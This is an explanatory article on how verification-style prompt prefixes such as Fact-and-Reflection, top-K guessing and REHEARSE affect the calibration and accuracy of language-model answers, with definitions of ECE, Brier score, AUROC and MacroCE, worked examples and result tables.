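# How prompt prefixes asking for careful verification change the calibration and accuracy of language-model answers

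## How confidence and calibration are measured, and what a prompt prefix can change

A prompt prefix is an instruction added before a question, or in the system prompt (the text a language model receives before a conversation starts), without changing the question itself. Typical examples are "Verify the facts first" and "consider several perspectives." People use prefixes hoping to get more accurate and less overconfident answers. To test whether they work, researchers compare the answers with those from a baseline prompt, which has the same question and answer format but no prefix.

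A prompt prefix can produce more correct answers, lower confidence, or confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones, and it can produce any of these without the others. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its prompts with the true-or-false item "The Sahara Desert is the largest desert in the world," which is false because the Antarctic desert is larger. If a model answers "True" with 85% confidence under the baseline prompt, adding "verify the facts first" before the question might lead it to recall Antarctica and switch to "False". It might instead keep the wrong answer and lower its confidence to 60%. Or it might lower its confidence to 60% on every question, including those it gets right. The last two outcomes look identical on the Sahara item, and only a large set of questions can distinguish them.

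The instructions fall roughly into three kinds. Some ask the model to check facts, as Fact-and-Reflection prompting does by requesting facts and sources before the answer. Others ask for alternatives, such as several candidate answers, several perspectives, or the case against the model's own choice. The third kind asks only for caution, and the SteerConf method builds on this approach. Listing facts or alternatives gives the model material that might change its answer, whereas a request for caution mostly gives it a reason to report lower confidence.

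Baseline prompts usually contain some instructions already, and the measured effect of a prefix is always relative to that baseline. For the Sahara item, Michael and colleagues tell the model to reason through the question first and to report a probability that honestly reflects its belief. An instruction to reason step by step before answering is called a chain-of-thought prompt. Reasoning models, which are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, do this without being asked.

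### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Stated confidence is the probability or degree of certainty that a model writes in its answer, such as "85%" or "highly likely". Papers usually call it verbalized confidence.

Token probability comes from the model's outputs and not from anything it writes about itself. A language model generates text in small units called tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* as the product of these steps:

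$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, and each factor is the probability of the next token given the question and the answer so far. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the *T*-th root before comparing answers of different lengths. In a multiple-choice test, they can simply use the probability of the letter "C" as the model's confidence in option C.

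P(True) is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The measure comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), in which the researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed it back as a proposed answer, and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) differs from the probability of the answer's own words, because a correct answer with many possible phrasings may have a low token probability in each of them and still get a high P(True). Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, with typical values close to 50%.

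These signals do not always agree, and studies differ on which is best. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested models trained on human feedback, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found stated confidence generally better calibrated than the models' answer probabilities, estimated from ten repeated samples. Michael and colleagues found the two close together in GPT-4o and two Llama models, with stated confidence slightly ahead. But in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models to rate every option of a multiple-choice question, including the wrong ones, and found stated percentages much worse than P(True) for most of the models. In the same experiments, stated percentages also depended on how the conversation was laid out, averaging 18 points higher when an identical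 answer appeared as the model's own than when it appeared as the user's.

Token probability can be a misleading measure of confidence when a model reasons before it answers. Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probability with correctness, but found that such reasoning spoiled the comparison, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" becomes very likely whatever the quality of the reasoning. Many verification prefixes make the model write more before it answers, so a rise in token probability may reflect the extra text rather than any gain in knowledge.

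Readers also judge a model's confidence from wording such as "probably" or "I am certain". A model is faithfully calibrated when the certainty its wording conveys matches the consistency of its repeated answers to the same question, whether or not those answers are true. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times and sounds sure each time is faithfully calibrated.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

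Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so a negative value means underconfidence. Because this measure is an average over all answers, overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others.

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents that cancellation between groups. It sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

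$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Lower is better. The result depends on where the bin edges lie, a choice that, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain, papers rarely justify.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

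$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that its answer is correct. On a four-option test, random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is a useful baseline.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance level is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Only the order of the confidences matters, so subtracting ten points from all of them doesn't change the AUROC. Psychologists also distinguish discrimination from calibration. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones sensitivity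 and treat it separately from calibration. Early results on discrimination were poor. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.627. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is a different quantity, which tracks how accurate the remaining answers are as the least confident ones are removed.

### One hundred questions under four prompts

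Suppose a model answers 100 questions under a baseline prompt, gets 70 right, and states 95% confidence every time. All the answers fall in one bin, so ECE is the gap between 0.95 and 0.70, or 0.25. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which gives a mean of 0.2725. Every right answer ties with every wrong one in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this baseline with three hypothetical prefixes.

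| Prompt | Right answers | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| Prefix that lowers every number | 70 | 75% on every answer | 0.05 | 0.2125 | 0.5 |
| Prefix that lowers only the wrong answers | 70 | 95% on right answers, 45% on wrong ones | 0.17 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Prefix that corrects ten answers | 80 | 95% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |

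A prefix that produces a lower ECE can be less useful than one that produces a higher ECE. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 70 are right. A prefix that moves every answer to 75% cuts ECE from 0.25 to 0.05, but no confidence threshold can then separate right answers from wrong ones. A prefix that lowers only the wrong answers to 45% leaves a gap of 0.05 for the 70 right answers and 0.45 for the 30 wrong ones, so ECE is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.17. With that prefix, a user who discards everything below 50% would keep all 70 right answers and discard all 30 wrong ones.

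In the extreme case, a model states its overall accuracy, 70%, as its confidence in every answer. Its ECE would be zero, a loophole that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but its Brier score would be 0.21, barely better than with the blanket cut. Poor calibration is also easier to correct afterwards than poor discrimination. If past data show that a model's 45% answers are always wrong, someone can relabel them as 0%, but no relabeling can separate answers that all carry the same 75%.

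AUROC is also not enough on its own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it doesn't take the confidence values themselves into account. A model that gave 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC, but would mislead anyone who read a single answer on its own.

ECE can also fall because accuracy rises. With the prefix that corrects ten answers, confidence stays at 95% and accuracy rises to 80%, so the gap shrinks to 0.15, although the model is no better at recognizing its remaining errors. An experimenter who reported only the drop in ECE might wrongly conclude that the prefix lowered the model's confidence.

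A partition of the Brier score that Murphy developed in 1973 helps to sort these cases out:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) + \text{calibration term} - \text{resolution}$$

The first term depends only on overall accuracy, *ā*. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within groups of equal confidence. Resolution measures how far accuracy in those groups departs from overall accuracy, and it is zero when all answers have the same confidence. The baseline score is 0.21 + 0.0625 − 0. The blanket cut reduces the calibration term to 0.0025 and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The selective prefix has the same calibration term as the baseline, 0.0625, and its whole gain comes from a resolution of 0.21. Correcting ten answers lowers the first term to 0.16 and, as a side effect, the calibration term to 0.0225.

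### The human experiments behind the prompts

Psychologists tried similar instructions on people long before anyone gave them to language models. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked volunteers two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered one set under ordinary instructions, then a second set in which they had to write down reasons for and against both options before choosing. Accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9% and mean confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, so overconfidence shrank from 9.1 to 2.8 points. Nearly two thirds of that reduction came from additional right answers, though the rise in accuracy was not statistically significant by itself. The Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Among its components, resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but only the change in calibration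 was statistically significant.

In a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people look for support anyway. Only the contradicting reason significantly improved the calibration score, and it was also the hardest to elicit. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing mostly supporting reasons, although the improvement held with them included.

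Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, found that telling people to consider the opposite possibility corrected their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They studied how people read evidence on social issues and tested impressions of personality, not how confident people were in factual answers, so the result supports "argue the other side" over "be careful" only by analogy. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, later proposed that considering any plausible alternative would work, not only the opposite one. Their proposal is the closest human precedent for prompts that request several perspectives.

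Considering missing information may matter as much for calibration as considering contrary evidence. In *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017), students answered four-option questions under one of three instructions. Those who listed two things they did not know reported 56.8% confidence, compared with 61.1% for students with no extra task, and their overconfidence was 15.5 points instead of 23.5. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. Students who listed reasons for an option they had rejected were as confident as those with no extra task, but they got more answers right (44.2% against 37.6%).

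In a follow-up with 250 participants and randomly drawn questions, listing unknowns again reduced overconfidence, from 5.5 to 0.8 points, but the earlier gain in accuracy from considering alternatives did not recur. The follow-up also tested whether listing unknowns simply lowers confidence on all topics. Overconfidence fell from 15.3 to 6.8 points on topics where people were normally overconfident, but confidence hardly changed on topics where they were well calibrated or underconfident. The difference between the two groups of topics narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence that listing unknowns lowers confidence only where it is too high is suggestive at best.

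Tian and colleagues say this tradition inspired them to ask a model for several guesses before it states its confidence. Michael and colleagues likewise suggest that prompts encouraging self-criticism might reduce overconfidence in models, but they did not test any.

### How overconfident models still are

In a preregistered study of May 2026, Michael and colleagues measured the baseline that prompts asking for careful verification would have to improve on. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4), and six were chat models (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1). Across six question sets, from science trivia to law-school logic problems, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

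That nine-point average combines overconfidence, which is greatest on hard questions, with underconfidence on easy ones. This strong hard-easy effect is also familiar from human judgment. The clearest evidence comes from LifeEval, a test the researchers built, in which a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states its confidence that the guess is within a given number of years. US government life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence and the true probability was 9.6%. When it could be off by 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence was lower on the harder task, but not by enough. Several models appeared to know the life tables from training, but the effect persisted in responses that showed no sign of this.

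Because of the hard-easy effect, the same prefix can improve calibration on one test and worsen it on another. On the logic problems, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and was right 36% of the time, so an instruction that lowered every stated confidence by ten points would improve its calibration. On reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, o3 stated 76% confidence and was right 98% of the time, so the same reduction would worsen its calibration. Interpreting a result for a cautious prefix therefore requires knowing how hard the questions were for that model.

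Calibration varies just as much among newer models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. It had the best Brier score, 0.103, which Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model at 82.7%, matched to three decimals. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting the true chance of being right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit of models answering questions as agents, recorded about 98% stated confidence for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol at about 82% accuracy, while Anthropic's Fable 5 ranged from close to calibrated to mildly overconfident. There are few developer figures to compare these with, since Sanz-Guerrero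 and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families.

Researchers must also decide how to handle responses that contain no usable answer, and a prefix that urges caution may well produce more of them. Michael and colleagues dropped such responses, including 54 in which a model hedged with phrases like "maybe", and kept only the questions that every model had answered. ConfidenceBench counts a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions. Under the Michael study's rule, a prefix that made a model decline its 30 hardest questions could raise measured accuracy without correcting any answers.

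## Asking for facts and sources before the answer

Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) prompting has a model state facts and their sources before answering. In *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed it to reduce overconfidence, so their experiments are an early and fairly direct test of whether stating facts first improves calibration.

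The researchers' worked example is the question "what does Jamaican people speak?" They first ask the model which facts the question needs, and it lists two: Jamaicans typically speak English, and Jamaican Creole, or Patois, is also common. They then ask for the sources of those facts, and it lists a page from the language-learning company Babbel and Wikipedia's article on Jamaican Creole. Next they ask for its reasoning, which concludes that Jamaicans speak two languages. Finally, they ask for an answer, and the model gives "English and Creole". They measure its confidence only after this final answer.

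The model never opens either page. It recalls both its facts and its sources from memory, and any of them may be wrong. FaR is slightly more than a prefix, because it consists of several requests and includes each output in the next request. But it leaves the question unchanged, and a user could combine the requests into a single instruction.

The idea comes from research on anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information they meet. Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a model might also stay too close to the first fact it recalls, and that collecting several facts before reasoning would help. They added the request for sources because they expected trustworthy sources to steady the reasoning that follows.

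### Knowledge prompting

An older technique also asked for facts first, with the aim of improving accuracy. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 five example questions, each paired with a helpful statement, then had it write up to 20 statements for each new question. A second model answered the question once without a statement and once with each statement, and the method kept the answer with the highest probability. On grade-school science questions, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 55.0% for a model not trained on the task, and from 76.7% to 80.3% for one that was.

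The same examples show why the technique might harm calibration. When asked whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others, the second model gave "yes" a probability of 1.00. After reading that the player with the lowest score wins, it gave "no" a probability of 1.00. The statement corrected the answer but left the confidence at its maximum. A false statement could presumably change a correct answer to a wrong one with equal confidence, and a method that keeps the most confident answer offers little protection against that.

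Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler version, without examples or selection. They added "Generate some knowledge about the question:" after the question and had the model answer using what it wrote.

### The GPT-3 experiment

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiment on text-davinci-003, an older model from the GPT-3 family, because they needed a model that could reason and whose token probabilities they could access. They took 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require combining several facts ("Did Aristotle use a laptop?"), and 100 factual questions with short answers from WebQuestions. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one after minor clean-up.

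They measured confidence by token probability, averaged over the words of the answer, and by P(True), then averaged the errors from the two measures. The main results therefore don't include confidence stated by the model.

Besides ECE, they used macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, which Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, had proposed as a remedy for ECE's weaknesses. MacroCE takes the average shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers and the average confidence on wrong ones, and gives the two equal weight:

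$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[(1-\bar{c}_{\text{right}}) + \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}}\Bigr] = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl[1-(\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}})\Bigr]$$

The two averages here are the mean confidence on right answers and on wrong answers. The second form shows that MacroCE depends only on the gap between them. A model that gives every answer the same confidence scores 0.5, whatever that confidence is, and a model with full confidence in its right answers and none in its wrong ones scores 0. Despite its name, MacroCE is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the size of the gap. An average gap of one percentage point gives a MacroCE of 0.495, even if confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

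A prefix that lowers every confidence by the same amount can therefore reduce ECE while leaving MacroCE unchanged. Si and colleagues found the same pattern with temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's confidences with a single constant. On one set of questions, it cut ECE from 41.0 to 12.5 (with errors multiplied by 100), while MacroCE moved only from 45.7 to 45.5. The rescaled confidences all lay between 10% and 50%, so they gave a user little help in choosing which answers to trust.

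The table gives the most important results for FaR, with both errors again multiplied by 100. In Self-Ask, the model first breaks the question into smaller ones. In the version shown here, it answers them all in one step.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | Mean ECE | Mean MacroCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (baseline) | 60.3 | 25.5 | 35.1 | 30.3 | 54.6 |
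| Knowledge | 69.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 33.0 | 73.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 67.2 | 25.0 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 62.3 |
| Self-Ask | 60.4 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 26.0 | 66.0 |
| FaR | 64.0 | 13.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 47.0 |

FaR had the lowest mean ECE and MacroCE of the nine prompts tested, one of which simulated a panel of experts. Zhao and colleagues report a 23.5% reduction in ECE, but their own figures, a drop from 30.3 to 22.8, give about 25%. Their reported 13.9% reduction in MacroCE matches the table.

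Knowledge prompting produced the most correct answers of any prompt, but its ECE was worse than the baseline's. Accuracy rose by almost ten points, which alone should have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, so confidence must have risen even more. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average token probability rose from about 86% to about 98%.

Part of FaR's improvement in ECE also comes from higher accuracy. FaR was 3.7 points more accurate than the baseline. ECE measured on token probability fell by 11.6 points, so roughly a third of that improvement could come from additional right answers and the rest from lower confidence. ECE measured on P(True) fell by only 3.5 points, which the accuracy gain alone could explain. The evidence that FaR makes the model less confident than the baseline does therefore comes mostly from the token-probability result.

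Token probability is a questionable measure of confidence here, because Zhao and colleagues average it over every word of the output. A bare "False" is usually a predictable word, whereas "False. There will need to be further research" contains many less predictable ones. A prompt that gets the model to add remarks may therefore lower the measured confidence even if the model's confidence in the answer "False" does not fall. The results for knowledge prompting are consistent with this. When the final request changed from "Answer:" to "Explain and Answer:", ECE on token probability dropped from 27.8 to 18.9, but on P(True) only from 38.1 to 35.4.

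The MacroCE values need even more caution. The measure cannot exceed 100 by definition, yet Zhao and colleagues report an average of 106.3 for stated confidence. The baseline's value on token probability, 67.8, would mean that the model was 36 points more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Both values make sense if someone added the two errors and forgot to halve the sum. But the baseline's value on P(True), 41.5, looks too small to be a sum. With 60.3% of answers right, a sum of 41.5 would allow an ECE of about 25 at most, and the reported ECE is 35.1. A very large difference in accuracy between the two question sets could just about reconcile these figures. If the table mixes sums and averages, even the ranking of prompts by MacroCE is unreliable, and so is the paper's finding that most prompts lower ECE but worsen MacroCE.

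Sampling error is also considerable because the two test sets have only 229 and 100 questions. An accuracy near 60%, averaged over both sets, has a standard error of about three points, and the results include no error ranges. The 3.7-point gap between FaR and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

### Which of the steps matter

Zhao and colleagues tested FaR with parts removed, and only the complete sequence beat the baseline on both ECE and MacroCE. The baseline had an ECE of 30.3 and a MacroCE of 54.6. Asking only for facts improved ECE to 26.4 but worsened MacroCE to 72.3. Asking for facts and sources gave an ECE of 29.5 and a MacroCE of 70.5, and asking for facts and reasoning gave 28.4 and 60.5.

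They conclude that every part is important. That is possible, but the request for sources had an odd effect. It made ECE three points worse when no reasoning followed and almost six points better when reasoning did. Perhaps naming a source helps only if the model then reasons about it, or perhaps differences of this size arise by chance or from small changes in wording.

A comparison within the paper supports the second explanation. The facts-only version of FaR asks which facts the question needs, while knowledge prompting asks for some knowledge about the question. Both then ask for an answer. Although the two prompts are nearly the same, their ECEs are 26.4 and 33.0, respectively. This 6.6-point difference is almost as large as the whole 7.5-point improvement attributed to FaR. Someone who writes their own version of "list the relevant facts first" therefore cannot count on reproducing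 either ECE.

Zhao and colleagues ruled out prompt length as a simple explanation for FaR's better calibration. FaR puts a lot of text before the final request, which alone might change confidence. When they varied the length of the final prompt for both FaR and chain-of-thought prompting, FaR still had the lower ECE on both sets of questions.

They also tried giving the model the correct, human-written facts that come with StrategyQA, such as the year of the first laptop for the question about Aristotle. With those facts in the prompt, ECE on token probability was 14.8, against 25.5 for the baseline, and adding the reasoning step lowered it to 13.6. The model's own facts gave 13.9 over both question sets, so human-written facts seem to have had no great advantage. But Zhao and colleagues report no accuracy for this experiment. True facts presumably produce more right answers, which would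 lower ECE even if confidence stayed the same. The experiment also goes beyond prefixes, since it gives the model information it may not have had.

### Expressing concern

Zhao and colleagues suggest that FaR lowers confidence because it leads the model to comment on the limits of its evidence, which they call expressing concern. When asked whether someone with celiac disease should avoid spaghetti, the model answered "False" and added that it depends on the ingredients. One of the facts it had listed was about gluten-free alternatives. When asked whether an owl monkey would enjoy a strawberry, it replied that current evidence did not allow an answer.

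Such remarks appeared in 8.8% of answers with FaR and 3.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, or about 29 and 13 answers if the shares refer to all 329 questions. When the researchers dropped the instruction to choose one answer, the share under FaR rose to 59.2%. Answers with a concern averaged 13.2% lower confidence and were also less often correct, so the remarks help identify questions that are hard for the model.

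Expressions of concern can hardly account for the whole improvement, though. If 8.8% of answers each lost even 20 points of confidence, the average over all answers would fall by less than two points, but the table implies that token probability fell by about eight. The distributions of confidence also shifted downward as a whole compared with chain-of-thought prompting. Expressing concern may be a sign of a broader change in the model's output, but the paper doesn't establish what that change is.

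The remarks could still be useful as a signal to look something up. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy improved by 68.0% when they added outside knowledge to the prompt only for questions on which the model had expressed concern, compared with 15.0% for an equally large random selection of questions. Part of this difference is expected, because questions that a model mostly gets wrong leave more room for improvement. The signal is useful to someone who can run only a limited number of searches because it identifies those questions.

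However, a remark about missing evidence may not accurately reflect the model's uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that adding FaR to a prompt that asks for expressions of uncertainty reduced faithful calibration.

### Did FaR trade accuracy for calibration?

FaR was 3.7 points more accurate than the baseline of asking the question alone, but 3.2 points less accurate than chain-of-thought prompting (64.0% against 67.2%) and 5.9 points less accurate than knowledge prompting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the loss in accuracy in an appendix and call it a kind of "calibration tax". They suggest that the fixed steps restrict the model's reasoning, or that FaR makes its answers more conservative.

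The second suggestion depends partly on how replies are scored. The reply about the owl monkey counts as wrong because the expected answer is "True" and the model gave neither option. Treating it as an abstention would leave fewer answers and perhaps raise the accuracy among them. Of the four answers with concerns that the paper prints, one is right, two are wrong and one is this refusal.

Switching from chain-of-thought prompts to FaR would have produced about three fewer correct answers per hundred but lowered ECE on token probability from 25.0 to 13.9. A reader who checks doubtful answers may prefer FaR for its lower confidence, but one who acts on every answer would want the extra correct ones.

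### Confidence that the model writes down

These ECE figures don't cover stated confidence, which is the kind a chatbot user sees. Zhao and colleagues measured it by adding "Confidence (0-1):" after the answer, but left it out of the main comparison because it performed worst. Over the eight prompts other than FaR, its ECE averaged 42.7, compared with 27.3 for token probability and 41.3 for P(True).

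The FaR paper opens with an example in which GPT-3.5 states higher confidence after it is asked for the facts behind its answer. A later plot of all answers shows lower stated confidence with FaR than with chain-of-thought prompting, though it is still too high. These results are compatible because the example involves only the request for facts, while the plot covers the full FaR sequence. Similarly, giving supporting reasons did not reduce overconfidence in Koriat and colleagues' volunteers. The facts a model collects for a question may well be mostly ones that support its first guess.

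### FaR on newer models

A later paper, *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, since revised), provides better evidence on stated confidence and uses FaR as a point of comparison. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (ten-option academic questions), TriviaQA (open factual questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Each result is the average of five runs on 500 questions, far more than in the GPT-3 experiment. The baseline prompt asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100%, but not for reasoning.

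In the table, each cell gives the baseline, then FaR, then a plain chain-of-thought prompt ("Let's think step by step").

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (× 100) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 / 51.9 / 67.5 | 53.4 / 29.2 / 23.1 | 0.565 / 0.658 / 0.656 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.0 / 66.3 / 80.6 | 45.2 / 29.3 / 15.1 | 0.558 / 0.622 / 0.663 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.3 / 75.3 / 76.0 | 15.9 / 19.4 / 17.9 | 0.721 / 0.739 / 0.736 |
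| o3-mini | 87.1 / 86.3 / 87.0 | 10.1 / 10.6 / 10.5 | 0.720 / 0.713 / 0.712 |
| Average | 63.5 / 70.0 / 77.8 | 31.1 / 22.1 / 16.6 | 0.641 / 0.683 / 0.692 |

On average, FaR improved accuracy by 6.5 points, ECE by 9 points and AUROC by 0.042. The plain chain-of-thought prompt, which doesn't ask for facts, did better on all three averages, so most of FaR's improvement here probably came from letting the model write something before it answered.

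Llama solved 12.8% of the GSM8K math problems under the baseline prompt, 45.8% with FaR and 85.1% with the chain-of-thought prompt. A grade-school math problem requires few facts, and listing them helps mainly because it lets the model do some of the calculation before answering. Without GSM8K, FaR's average gain in accuracy shrinks to 2.3 points, and ECE falls from 27.3 to 22.0.

The two reasoning models gained almost nothing, as expected if they already work through questions without being asked. FaR left gpt-oss-20B's accuracy unchanged overall and made its ECE worse. On TriviaQA, its accuracy rose slightly with FaR, from 66.2% to 67.6%, but its ECE also rose, from 23.2 to 25.7. Its stated confidence apparently increased more than its accuracy, as GPT-3's token probability had with knowledge prompting.

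FaR worked best with Llama on TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 19.9 to 8.9 and AUROC rose from 0.650 to 0.750. Accuracy was 72.6% with and without FaR, so the improvement can't be explained by more right answers. The chain-of-thought prompt did less well on both measures (15.6 and 0.733). This suggests that recalling facts can help a small model recognize which factual questions it doesn't know the answer to. None of the other three models improved as much on the same questions, and both measures got slightly worse for the two reasoning models.

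Fang and colleagues' version of FaR asks for facts and reflection in a single prompt and omits the sources. Omitting them could weaken the method, since doing so erased most of the gain in ECE in the GPT-3 experiment. But unlike the original, this version also tells the model to reflect on how certain it is and accepts no confidence above 99%, which could improve calibration. Llama's result on TriviaQA might be due as much to the request to consider its certainty as to the facts.

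### A record of past answers as a prefix

Fang and colleagues' own method, REHEARSE, gives the model facts about itself rather than about the question. The model first plays a game of 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stating its confidence each time. Confident answers earn more points if right but lose even more if wrong. At 90% confidence the model gains 55 points or loses 87, and at 99% it gains 60 or loses 187. The complete record, with running averages and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident," then goes before every new question, followed by the chain-of-thought instruction. Making the record requires 50 questions with known answers, and the record adds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens to each prompt.

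REHEARSE reached an average ECE of 13.0, the lowest in the study, with 77.4% accuracy. The chain-of-thought instruction alone accounts for all of the accuracy gain and most of the improvement in ECE. Adding the record to it lowered ECE from 16.6 to 13.0, but accuracy barely changed and AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.677. This suggests that the record lowered confidence overall without improving how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In o3-mini, the record alone lowered ECE from 10.1 to 8.0 and AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684.

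The models may be responding more to the remarks in the record than to the scores. Fang and colleagues compared their scoring rule with a symmetric one, under which right and wrong answers at the same confidence earn and lose equal amounts. The symmetric rule is not proper, though they describe both rules as proper, like the Brier score. Under the symmetric rule, a model that thinks it has a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming the highest confidence allowed. Yet the prefixes from the two games worked almost equally well, and ECE differed by an average of 1.1 points over two models and two sets of questions. A short game was often enough. With 10 rounds instead of 50, Llama's ECE on the math problems was 7.7 rather than 10.6, and with 100 rounds its ECE on MMLU-Pro rose from 32.9 to 38.2.

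## Asking for several answers or for the opposing case

Some prompts ask the model to challenge its first guess by giving rival answers, the opinions of several experts, or the reasons an opponent might win. Their effects have varied, and only some of the experiments used questions with right answers.

### Several guesses with a probability each

Top-K prompting asks a model for its K most likely answers, with a probability for each. Tian and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, tell the model to give only these answers and their probabilities. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's final answer, and that probability is its stated confidence. The baseline prompt makes the same request but for a single answer.

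Listing rivals can lower confidence because only one of several incompatible answers can be right, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. If a model would give a single answer 95% but then lists three rivals at 10% each, it has at most 70% left for the first. On an easy question the rivals are implausible, and the first answer's probability can stay high. Top-K should therefore lower confidence mainly on questions where the model has serious alternatives, which would improve discrimination as well as calibration. But the prompt doesn't say that the probabilities must add up to 100% or that the guesses must be incompatible.

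Tian and colleagues tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the accepted one. The table gives ECE (× 100) for one, two and four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.8 / 5.0 / 5.4 | 23.4 / 13.2 / 6.5 | 38.9 / 36.1 / 20.3 |
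| GPT-4 | 2.4 / 2.5 / 4.1 | 20.1 / 14.0 / 5.6 | 35.0 / 31.5 / 19.8 |
| Claude 1 | 4.9 / 4.6 / 7.5 | 26.5 / 20.7 / 15.1 | 44.0 / 45.0 / 37.2 |
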